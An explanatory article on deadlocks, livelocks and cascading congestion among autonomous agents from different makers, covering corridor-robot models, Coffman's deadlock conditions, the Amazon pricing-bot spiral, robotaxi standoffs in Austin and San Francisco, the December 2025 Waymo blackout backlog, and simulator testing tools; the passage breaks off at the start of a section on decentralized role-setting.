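# Collisions, deadlocks and congestion among autonomous agents built by different makers

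## Deadlock, oscillation and congestion among agents built separately

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a person choosing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, delivery drones and share-trading programs. Most belong to a fleet, which is all the agents that one operator runs, usually with the same software. Fleets from different makers now share streets, aisles, airspace and markets, but their makers design and test them separately. Even if each agent passes its own tests, the group can still jam, swing back and forth or collide. Computer scientists encountered this problem in the 1960s, when programs competed for a single machine's tape drives and disks, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

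### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose a hospital corridor is just wide enough for one delivery robot. Robot A enters from the west end and robot B from the east, and they meet in the middle. The outcome depends on what each robot's program does when something blocks the robot's way.

If both programs wait for the way to clear, both robots stand still forever. This is a deadlock, a standstill in which each agent in a circle, here of only two, waits for the next one to move.

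If both robots are programmed to back out to make room, they leave the corridor, find it empty, drive in and meet again. This is a livelock, in which both keep moving but neither gets nearer its goal. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) describes a warehouse version in which two storage machines repeatedly retreat from the same shelf to let each other in.

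Oscillation overlaps with livelock, and people often confuse the two. In an oscillation, the group cycles through the same states or swings ever wider without settling. Backing in and out of the corridor is both. But Müller points out that livelock can occur without oscillation, when agents dodge one another in a new way each time and never repeat a state.

*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots in doorways and hallways, defines a collision by the space each robot occupies. Let C_A(t) be the set of points that robot A occupies at time t, and C_B(t) the set that robot B occupies. The robots collide at t if the two sets have any point in common. In practice, engineers add a safety margin around each robot, so two robots can "collide" in a simulation without touching.

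Cascading congestion is a local delay that creates further delays faster than the system can clear them, and it needs more than two robots. If A and B block the corridor for a minute and another robot arrives every ten seconds, six more will be queuing by the end of that minute. If the queue reaches back across a junction, it also stops robots that were never going to use the corridor, and those form queues of their own. Roughly, the jam spreads if each delayed robot holds up more than one other, and dies out if each holds up fewer.

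Delivery robots have had mild versions of these problems on sidewalks. In January 2024, two Starship robots delivering groceries in Cambridge, England, came face to face and stayed there for "a few minutes", according to a passer-by quoted in *Co-op delivery robot has hilarious 'standoff' on streets* (Cutler, 2024). Futurism described a similar meeting in Hollywood between two robots that both appeared to belong to Serve Robotics. In Chicago, a cluster of Coco robots clogged a sidewalk after several of them rerouted at the same moment on leaving their station. The company blamed a deployment error, according to *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), and nothing in the report suggests that the congestion cascaded. Each of these cases involved, or seems to have involved, only one maker's robots. Standoffs also happen between vehicles from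 different makers. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes one between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab in Austin in October 2026.

### The four conditions for deadlock

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) lists four conditions that must all hold before a deadlock can exist. The paper is about computer programs, but it explains deadlock with a traffic jam in which cars fill the four sides of a square and each car at a corner wants the patch of road under the next car. Road space is the resource there, and also in the corridor, which can be divided into a west half and an east half, each with room for one robot. A is in the west half and needs the east half, while B is in the east half and needs the west. Because a deadlock needs all four conditions, a designer can prevent it by removing any one of them.

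Mutual exclusion means that only one agent can use a resource at a time. A half-corridor holds one robot, so it meets this condition. A passing bay removes the condition by letting B pull in while A drives by, but it takes up floor space. Coffman and colleagues warn that nobody can remove this condition for every resource. For example, two programs cannot safely update one file at once, nor can two robots stand on one tile.

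Hold and wait means that an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more, as robot A does when it occupies the west half of the corridor and waits for the east half. If every robot must secure both halves before it enters, whichever robot gets the corridor drives straight through, and the other waits outside, where it blocks nobody. An exclusive claim on a piece of space for a period of time is called a reservation. Reserving the whole corridor leaves some of it unused, because the east half is empty while A crosses the west half, and B could have been using it.

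No pre-emption means that nothing can take a resource away from the agent that holds it. In the corridor, nothing can make A give up its half. A rule that sends one robot back removes the condition. A Starship spokesman told Cutler that the company has such a rule for road crossings, under which the robot on the traffic island reverses or moves aside and the robot on the crossing advances. Backing up loses progress, which is why Coffman and colleagues thought pre-emption convenient only where a task can easily save its state and resume later. The rule also has to pick out one robot, because if every blocked robot has to reverse, both will, and the deadlock becomes a livelock.

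Circular wait means that the chain of waiting closes on itself, with A waiting for B and B waiting for A. The remedy is to number the west half 1 and the east half 2, and require every robot to claim them in that order, whichever way it is going. A, eastbound, claims 1 and then 2, as it would have done anyway. B, westbound, has to claim 1, the far half, before it may claim 2 and drive in, so it stays outside while A holds 1. The same rule works for any number of robots and stretches of floor. A robot only ever waits for a stretch with a higher number than any it holds, so the numbers rise along a chain of waiting robots and the chain cannot return to its start. One-way aisles, which many warehouses use, are a cruder way to prevent circular wait.

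Designers can also leave all four conditions in place and manage the risk. Müller illustrates the choice with two robots approaching narrow aisles from opposite ends. The planner can make each aisle permanently one-way, which prevents deadlock but makes some trips longer. A traffic light can admit one robot at a time, which keeps the aisle open in both directions but requires every robot to obey it. Or the operator can let deadlocks happen, detect them, and order one robot to reverse.

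### Finding a deadlock with a wait-for graph

Spotting a deadlock is easy if somebody knows who is waiting for whom. A wait-for graph is a diagram with an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it waits for. Put three robots on a small ring of corridors with three stretches, one robot to a stretch. A is on stretch 1 and wants stretch 2. B is on stretch 2 and wants stretch 3. C is on stretch 3 and wants stretch 1. The graph has three arrows:

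A → B → C → A

The arrows from A lead back to A. When every waiting agent has just one blocker, a closed loop like this is a deadlock. If C wants an exit instead of stretch 1, the last arrow disappears and the agents are only in a queue. C leaves, B moves up, and then A does.

If a robot D is also waiting to enter stretch 1, its arrow points to A, and no arrow points to D. D is stuck like the others, but removing it would not free any of them, so an operator has to move A, B or C. The graph therefore shows both whether there is a deadlock and which robots to move to break it.

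Coffman and colleagues drew a related graph with the resources as its points. They showed that a loop is always necessary for a deadlock, but is sufficient only when there is one unit of each resource, not when several units would do equally well. For example, a robot that would accept either of two charging bays may belong to a loop through one bay and escape when the other comes free.

The method also misses livelock, because robots that keep backing out and driving in are never waiting, so there are no arrows to draw. And it only works if all the arrows are collected in one place. A single operator can do this for its own fleet, but if A, B and C belong to three companies, each company sees only that its own robot has stopped behind another company's, which happens many times a day and is usually not a deadlock.

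### How long two robots take to sort themselves out

Real robots rarely wait forever, because their makers add a timer or some randomness. A simple model shows how much that helps. Robots A and B face each other at the two ends of the corridor and act in rounds. In each round, A advances with probability p and B independently advances with probability q. If exactly one advances, it gets through and the deadlock ends. If both wait, nothing changes. If both advance, they meet in the middle, stop before colliding and back out.

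Exactly one robot advances when A goes and B waits, or the other way round:

s = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The chance s is the same in every round, so the expected number of rounds is 1/s. The expected number of times the robots meet nose to nose before one gets through is pq/s, and each of these meetings could cause a collision.

| Pair | p | q | Chance that exactly one advances | Expected rounds | Expected meetings in the middle |
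|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cautious robots | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 0.06 |
| Two bold robots | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Two robots tossing a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| One bold, one cautious | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| Agreed tie-break rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cautious pair is as slow as the bold pair, because cautious robots keep waiting while bold ones keep driving at each other. Making a robot more assertive, which is the natural response to complaints that it hesitates, gains nothing here if the robot opposite receives the same update. The averages also hide some long deadlocks, since either pair still has a 14 per cent chance of being stuck after ten rounds, compared with 0.1 per cent for the pair that tosses coins.

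Identical robots take two rounds on average at best. When p equals q, the formula for s becomes 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Memory does not help, because the robots have identical histories, and so identical probabilities, until some round separates them. Without randomness, p and q are both 0 or both 1, so s is zero and the robots never get through.

A tie-break rule that all parties know in advance gives two agents in the same situation different roles. For example, a rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first would settle the tie in one round. But it works only if both robots can read both numbers and both makers have adopted the same rule.

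### Different conventions and identical roles

Two causes of these failures are easy to confuse, and they call for different repairs.

Agents of different designs can follow conflicting conventions. Suppose one maker's robots follow the rule that the northbound robot goes first, and another's follow the rule that the southbound robot does. Two robots that share either rule always get past each other in one round. But if a northbound robot from the first maker meets a southbound robot from the second, both advance in every round. If the first maker's robot is southbound and the second's is northbound, both wait in every round.

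The other cause is symmetry between identical designs. Two robots that run the same software and see mirror images of the same scene do the same thing. Chandra and colleagues describe two robots approaching a narrow doorway, where several collision-free solutions are equally good and the pair can end in deadlock or oscillation unless some mechanism breaks the symmetry. Müller traces the puzzle back to the eleventh-century philosopher al-Ghazālī, who described a thirsty man with two identical glasses of water in front of him and no reason to prefer either.

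Robots of different designs may follow conflicting conventions, and their makers have to agree on a rule to prevent this. But mixing designs can also break symmetry, as the bold and cautious pair in the table shows. Identical robots already share all their rules and need only a difference between them, such as a serial number or a coin toss, to break the symmetry.

The best measurements of clashing conventions come from games. The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles which of several workable solutions people use. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that artificial agents acquire such regularities when they train with copies of themselves. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, reproduce scores for a cooperative cooking game, Overcooked V2. On one kitchen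 layout, agents trained with their own copies averaged 172 when paired with those copies and 36 when paired with agents from a separate training run. On another layout the score fell from 195 to 40, and on the remaining four the mixed pairs scored below zero. The separate runs used the same algorithm and differed only in the random numbers that started them, so even agents from a single maker can learn incompatible conventions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that the mixed pairs fail because neither agent knows which convention the other has learned.

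It is uncertain how far this applies to robots and vehicles, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) ran the same kind of test in simulated traffic with five independently trained sets of agents, and mixed groups did about as well as groups of copies. Perhaps agents need fewer shared conventions on roads than in kitchens, because lanes already determine much of who goes where. But all five sets came from the same training method, so the result is weak evidence about cars from five companies.

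Agreeing on a training method may by itself prevent many of the clashes between agents built separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, imitated independent developers by writing 22 variants of one training rule, Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary conventions. They kept the 11 whose agents played a cooperative card game competently with their own copies. Agents from different variants scored 4.85 together, against 4.89 for separately trained agents of the same variant, a difference well within the margin of error. The test covered only one game and one rule, and one team wrote all the variants. Other-Play can also leave agents with no signal to coordinate on, according to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In removing the clashing habits, training also removes whatever would have told the two agents apart.

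Newer agents do better with unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues asked AI coding agents to write a program for playing the cooking game, and told them that it would have to work with partners developed by others. The programs from GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with their own copies and 191 with those from separate runs on the first layout, and 213 and 211 on the second. The coding agents could test their programs only against copies, so the instruction to expect unfamiliar partners and the use of more capable models seem to have helped. But on one layout where partners have to form a convention during the game, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 with copies and only 120 with programs from other runs.

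### What separate testing misses

Both failures arise between two robots, so a maker that tests one robot in an empty corridor learns nothing about either cause. With no other traffic, the robot drives through whether its p is 0.1 or 0.9, and whether it gives way to northbound or southbound traffic.

Testing with two of the maker's own robots is better, and would expose a symmetric standoff if the testers happened to stage a head-on meeting. It cannot expose a clash of conventions, since both robots follow the same one, so the northbound-first robots would pass every test. To find such a clash, a maker needs its competitors' robots. Five makers have ten mixed pairs, and whenever one maker changes its software, four of those pairs need retesting. Even then, tests in pairs would not find the three-robot loop on the ring of corridors.

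Computer scientists sometimes call such failures emergent. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, used the word for behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of a system's components. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, concluded that such failures are probably just unexpected rather than emergent. The corridor supports that conclusion, because anyone who knew both p and q could easily calculate the delay, but each company knows only one of them.

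### The $23 million book about flies

None of this requires physical robots. In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he watched the page for days and worked out the cause.

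Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using programs to set their prices. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheapest. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Start with bordeebook at $100 and the loop is easy to follow. Profnath goes to $99.83, bordeebook to $126.84, profnath to $126.63, bordeebook to $160.89. A full cycle multiplies each price by

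0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which doubles it about every three days. The gap between the sellers oscillated, from a fraction of a per cent to 27 per cent and back, while the level climbed without limit. On the second day Eisen saw bordeebook's copy reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles at that rate give the peak price, $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, to within a hundred dollars. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much.

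Each rule makes sense on its own. Slightly undercutting a competitor is ordinary retail practice. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath. But each program based its price on the rival's, which was a slightly altered version of its own last price rather than independent information about what the book was worth.

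This was a clash between different designs. Testing either program against a competitor with a fixed price would have missed it, because both programs settle after a single step. In a test against copies, two of profnath's programs would lower the price by about a third of a per cent per cycle, slowly enough for a tester to overlook, while two of bordeebook's would raise it by 61 per cent per cycle, which anyone would see within days. Prices rise without limit if the product of the two programs' factors is above 1, and sink towards zero if it is below 1. Neither seller could calculate that product, since each knew only its own factor, but either could have stopped the climb alone. Eisen remarked that neither program had a built-in sanity check on its prices. A ceiling of $200 in bordeebook's program would have held profnath's price at $199.66.

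## Robotaxis blocking one another in Austin and San Francisco

Robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, and in some cities they now share the streets with competitors' robotaxis as well as with people. In Austin, Texas, Google's sister company Waymo has sold rides since March 2025. Amazon's Zoox arrived in March 2026, and Tesla opened its Cybercab service to the public on 4 September. By late October someone had filmed one car from each company stuck on the same street. In San Francisco, where nearly all the driverless taxis in 2025 were Waymos, Waymo's cars also blocked one another, most seriously during a power cut that December.

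### The standoffs in Austin

The fullest written account of the October standoff is 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a short item from a Chinese technology site. Cars were parked along both sides of the street, leaving a narrow gap where a Waymo and a Zoox came face to face and a Cybercab got stuck with them. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward and did not give way. The Cybercab tried to make room by reversing, but moved back and forth repeatedly without clearing the jam.

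Herger, who had posted the video on his blog the day before, adds only that people had already seen "duels" between robotaxis. Neither account names the street, gives the length of the standoff or explains how it ended. No Austin newspaper or broadcaster seems to have covered it, and none of the three companies seems to have commented. The only source for the sequence of moves is therefore one unnamed witness.

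快科技 calls the standoff a deadlock and attributes it to separate algorithms that cannot negotiate who goes first. If the witness is right, at least the Cybercab was in a livelock, since it kept moving. A car that pushes forward and one that yields should get past each other quickly, like the bold and cautious robots in the corridor, so it is odd that the jam lasted. The third car may be the reason. If the Cybercab was behind the Zoox, its backing up would have freed no car unless the Zoox backed up too. Neither account gives the Cybercab's position, so this explanation is a guess, as is the idea that the three makers' rules conflicted.

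Two cars from the same maker can get stuck in almost the same way. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a clip of two Waymos that met on a street wide enough for only one car and repeatedly tried to edge past each other. The uploader called it "10 minutes of amusement".

In the second Austin case, which was photographed, Chase Dowling was riding in a Cybercab when a Waymo "turned right at the light directly into the wrong lane" and stopped nose to nose with it, while another Waymo came up behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Dowling's posts of 3 November but quotes neither company and does not report how the cars got out.

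On Dowling's account, this standoff began with a driving error by a Waymo, which was in the wrong lane. It would have blocked a human driver too, and an agreement between Tesla and Waymo about who goes first would not have kept it out of that lane. Such an agreement might have helped afterwards, because the Cybercab could not back away until the Waymo behind it did, and Tesla had no control over that car. Waymo could perhaps have solved the problem alone, since it ran the cars at both ends of the standoff.

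### Three Waymos on a dead-end street

On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood, and residents could not drive out. "Are they just going to stay there forever?" a man asks in a video of the incident, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). This time Waymo explained what had happened. Two of the cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn, the company said in a statement reported in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The third was coming down the hill and could not get past.

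The standoff was probably not a deadlock in the strict sense, because the cars were not all waiting for one another. The two that had touched seem to have been waiting for Waymo's roadside team, and the third was waiting for them. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that when a worker arrived and opened the door of the car that stood sideways across the street, that car backed up by itself, and only then could the other drive uphill. According to *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025), Waymo said that both cars were empty and that its staff then drove them back to the depot manually.

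Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that people use eye contact and body language to resolve such encounters, while driverless cars follow rigid rules and may hesitate when several of them meet. That may be true of head-on encounters, but it doesn't explain why these cars did not move after they touched.

Identical cars also jam without meeting head-on, because whatever stops one of them stops the rest. In April 2024, six Waymos stalled before a freeway on-ramp in San Francisco, and human drivers got out and moved traffic cones to get past them. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a queue of 23 Waymos behind a van on Brannan Street. The van had apparently stopped in the lane, and the cars would not cross a double solid line to pass it. The queue formed because many cars obeying the same traffic rule were on the street, not because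 they were in conflict with one another.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks remote assistance staff to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits at the junction for the answer. These staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond when a car asks for help, and the car may reject their advice.

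Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest.

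According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. The company began recalling cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot.

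*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. Waymos obstructed public transit in seven of the incidents, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

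The two accounts don't match perfectly. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo out of the way soon after 2:20 p.m., well before the surge, and complaints peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. The late peak is probably because suspending the service stops new trips but leaves cars on the street, and they may have to cross several more dark junctions to reach a depot.

Waymo cautioned that not all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, and that some were due to ordinary congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle. The filing has no breakdown by cause and no figure for a normal Saturday, so outsiders cannot tell how many stops the blackout added. Three days later, Waymo reported in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Even if all the stops had been at dark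 signals, most crossings would have involved no long wait.

The 96 per cent figure is only partly reassuring, because it counts a car that drives on after three minutes the same as one that drives on after fifty. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 but declined to tell the supervisors, the city's legislators, how long its cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and each car stopped about twice on average.

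### How requests for help pile up

In its own filing, Waymo's competitor Tesla (2026) attributed the delays to more requests than Waymo's remote assistance could handle, and Waymo's account is much the same. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars worldwide, or one for every 43 cars. It has not published the number on duty during the blackout. Such a ratio can work well when cars rarely ask for help and do so at different times, but a blackout makes many of them ask at once.

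An invented example shows how quickly this goes wrong. Suppose a company has 300 cars in a city and ten remote staff, who each take one minute to handle a request, so together they can answer ten a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request per hour of driving, so about five requests arrive each minute, and staff answer each one immediately.

Then the lights go out, and each car needs an answer after every 20 minutes of driving. With all 300 cars moving, 15 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer only ten, so at first the queue grows by five cars a minute. It levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. Staff release ten cars a minute, and each drives for 20 minutes before its next request, so at most 10 × 20 = 200 cars can be driving. The other 100 are standing, each for 100/10 = 10 minutes.

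| Invented case | Cars standing, out of 300 | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, one request per hour of driving | 5 | 1 minute |
| Blackout, one request per 20 minutes of driving | 100 | 10 minutes |
| Same blackout, but a third of the answers are wasted | 167 | 25 minutes |
| Same blackout, but cars ask half as often | 7 | 1 minute |

In the second row, demand exceeds capacity by only 50 per cent, but each stop lasts ten times as long as on a normal day. Every stop still ends with the car driving on by itself, so the company could truthfully report that 100 per cent of its stops resolved without a tow truck, even while a third of its fleet was stopped in the road.

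If a car gets an answer but cannot move because another car is in the way, as in the third row, the answer is wasted and the car has to request help again later. Staff then do the same amount of work but release fewer cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected something similar, writing that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could create "spiraling delays" worse than the shortage of staff alone would cause. Smith labelled this as speculation, alongside two other possibilities: that the outage had cut the wireless link, or that the cars were rejecting the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports the idea of a backlog, though not necessarily a badly managed one.

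At the March hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline for first responders. With so many cars stopped, a dispatcher calling to have one moved could be left on hold.

Waymo's main fix corresponds to the last row of the table. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request fewer human checks at dark signals. The drawback is that cars will cross more junctions without these checks, which Waymo introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. In December almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that he had phoned Waymo's co-chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of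 Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo now also ranks operational problems by priority and has given its hotline dispatchers more training.

More staff would also help. In the example, having 15 instead of 10 would nearly eliminate the queue, but two thirds of them would be idle on a normal day. Waymo would not tell the supervisors when it planned to increase its capacity. Senator Markey has since asked federal regulators to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

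### Releasing the cars in the right order

Smith noticed that some robotaxis in images of the blackout were blocking other robotaxis, and argued that staff may have to free particular cars before others, or together with them. Suppose car A has stopped in a junction directly in front of car B. B sends a help request at 5:20 and A sends one at 5:25. Staff who handle requests in order of arrival would start with B, but B can't move until A does, so they should start with A.

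The cars at the front of a jam are obvious when only two are involved, but with a hundred, staff need something like a wait-for graph, which shows which car is waiting for which. Smith warned that finding them may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. But if all the cars in the jam belong to one company, it at least knows where they are and which have asked for help.

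Waymo's cars also met one of the four conditions for deadlock, hold and wait, because they kept their place in the junction while they waited for an answer. A car that pulled over first would wait just as long but block fewer others, though pulling over is not always possible, especially on streets that are already full. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard definitions should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Under the usual scale of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

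### One maker's cars or several

The number of standoffs does not show how much mixing makers matters, because cars from different makers had different chances of meeting in the two cities. Smart Cities Dive reported that at the time of the blackout, Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers on board and Zoox ran a limited, invitation-only service. Almost every meeting between driverless taxis there was therefore between two Waymos, so almost every standoff would be too. In a city with three fleets of equal size whose cars met at random, two meetings in three would be between different makers. Most standoffs there would then involve different makers, even if cars were no more likely to block a rival's car than one from their own fleet.

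The videos are also selective. People are more likely to film three robotaxis from rival companies stuck nose to nose than two from the same company, and they rarely film robotaxis that pass each other smoothly.

Official records are not yet much help in correcting for this. Zhou found that the federal data on more than 1,400 Waymo crashes did not distinguish between crashes with human drivers and crashes with other driverless cars. In California, Waymo treats its routine stoppage data as confidential and released the blackout total as an exception, so San Francisco cannot see where or for how long the cars stopped. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, and new state rules were not due to take effect until May 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A fair comparison of makers would require knowing how often cars from each pair of makers meet on narrow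 streets, and how often they get stuck. Such numbers are easier to get from simulator tests than from real streets.

The San Francisco cases show that driverless cars can jam even when they all come from the same maker. Alvarez cites Waymo's own figure of 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, but a good crash record does not rule out jams.

Mixing makers probably matters more for fixing the problem. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KTVU that when a Waymo does something wrong, engineers can patch the software and update every car in the fleet at once. That works when all the cars in a jam are Waymos. In the October standoff in Austin, a patch from one company would have changed only one of the three cars, and it might have made things worse if another company had changed its own car at the same time.

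The same problem arises when clearing stopped cars during a blackout. If a Zoox is in the junction and a Waymo is behind it, their requests for help go to different companies, and Waymo's staff cannot move the Zoox to the front of Zoox's queue. San Francisco expects several more companies on its streets. SFMTA has asked the state to require each of them to write an emergency plan, consult the city about it and test it in joint exercises with public agencies. The proposed requirements do not include a way for one company to ask another to move a car.

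## Testing and coordinating driverless cars of different makes

Researchers using a simulator can choose which cars meet and repeat the same encounter hundreds of times, which they can't do on a street. So far they have mostly tested copies of one driving system against each other. They have also tested remedies in simulators, including driving styles that settle who goes first and roadside computers that override the cars.

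### Provoking deadlocks in a simulator

Few cars deadlock when they start at random places and times, so a tester has to guide them into deadlocks and then detect them. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does both in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

To distinguish deadlocked cars from those stopped at a red light or in a queue, the tool needs a wait-for graph. Driving software does not report what a car is waiting for, so the tool infers each arrow in the graph from movement. It draws an arrow from car A to car B if A has been practically motionless for five seconds and the path A was following just before it stopped, extended forwards, conflicts with B's predicted path in both place and time. If the arrows form a closed loop, the tool records a deadlock.

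To provoke a deadlock, the tool runs a scenario, scores it, changes it and keeps the new version if the score improves. A scenario scores well if many of the cars' paths cross and if two cars reach a crossing point slowly and at nearly the same time. Paths in the same lane do not count, because a car rarely waits for the one behind it. If car A reaches a crossing point after 12 seconds and car B after 18, the tool makes A set off three seconds later and B three seconds earlier, so that both should arrive at 15 seconds. If the paths hardly cross, the tool adds a car whose route crosses more of the others, up to a limit of about six cars.

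Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems, Roach and OpenCDA, at a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Roach learned to drive by trial and error, while OpenCDA consists of separate modules and lets cars communicate. Each run lasted two hours, long enough for about 100 scenarios, and the figures are averages of five runs. Across both systems, the tool flagged 188.2 deadlock scenarios, and the best alternative, DoppelTest, flagged 58.8. DoppelTest is an earlier tool that also runs several self-driving cars together but looks for safety violations. People watched the recordings and confirmed 94.6 of the 188.2, or about half.

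| Driving system | STCLocker, flagged | STCLocker, confirmed | DoppelTest, flagged | DoppelTest, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 65.4 | 46.4 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| OpenCDA | 122.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| Both | 188.2 | 94.6 | 58.8 | 34.2 |

Roach and OpenCDA had almost the same number of confirmed deadlocks, and the confirmed figures are the better guide. This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Cheng and colleagues were surprised that Roach deadlocked less than OpenCDA, and suggested that OpenCDA's cooperation rules are too sensitive to the order in which cars make decisions. Even so, communication did not visibly help. In one OpenCDA case, a car slowed down to join a platoon (a group of cars driving in close formation) while the platoon's lead car slowed down to avoid it, and both ended up waiting.

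In each test, every car ran a copy of the same system, so these deadlocks arose between cars of the same design. The method would also work for cars of different designs, since it needs only their movements, not their code. Rival companies would still have to run their software in the same simulator.

### Searching for collisions between interacting cars

In an ordinary simulator test, one self-driving car meets vehicles that follow a script. Such a test can miss collisions that happen only when both vehicles are self-driving. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A self-driving car avoids a scripted vehicle, and also avoids it when the two swap places. But when self-driving software controls both vehicles, they collide because each changes course in response to the other.

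Their tool, EVITA, searches for such cases by counting interactions. It records an interaction whenever a car changes its planned path and another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign probably caused the change. It sorts interactions by how the plan shifted, for example forwards, or backwards and to the left. The search starts with ten random scenarios, then alters and recombines them, favouring those with many interactions, unfamiliar kinds of interaction and few cars. Fewer cars make it easier for engineers to see what went wrong.

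Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest on two driving systems. On Baidu's Apollo, in a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, and DoppelTest found 30 of four kinds. On FrenetiX, an open-source path planner, EVITA found more kinds of collision than DoppelTest on all five suburban roads and highways, and more collisions in total on four of them.

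The researchers conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit that, but the Apollo results do not, because DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but far fewer kinds of collision. EVITA's smaller scenarios or choice of starting positions may explain part of its success.

EVITA checks for collisions and broken traffic rules, but not for deadlock. If two cars stopped nose to nose, they would stay there until the scenario timed out, and EVITA would record no violation. As in the deadlock tests, all the cars in a scenario ran the same system.

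### Settling the roles without messages

When two cars meet in a narrow street, usually either one can pull in and let the other through. Makers typically decide in advance which car should yield, with a priority rule or through training. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, propose that a car should instead decide during the encounter, based on what the other car does.

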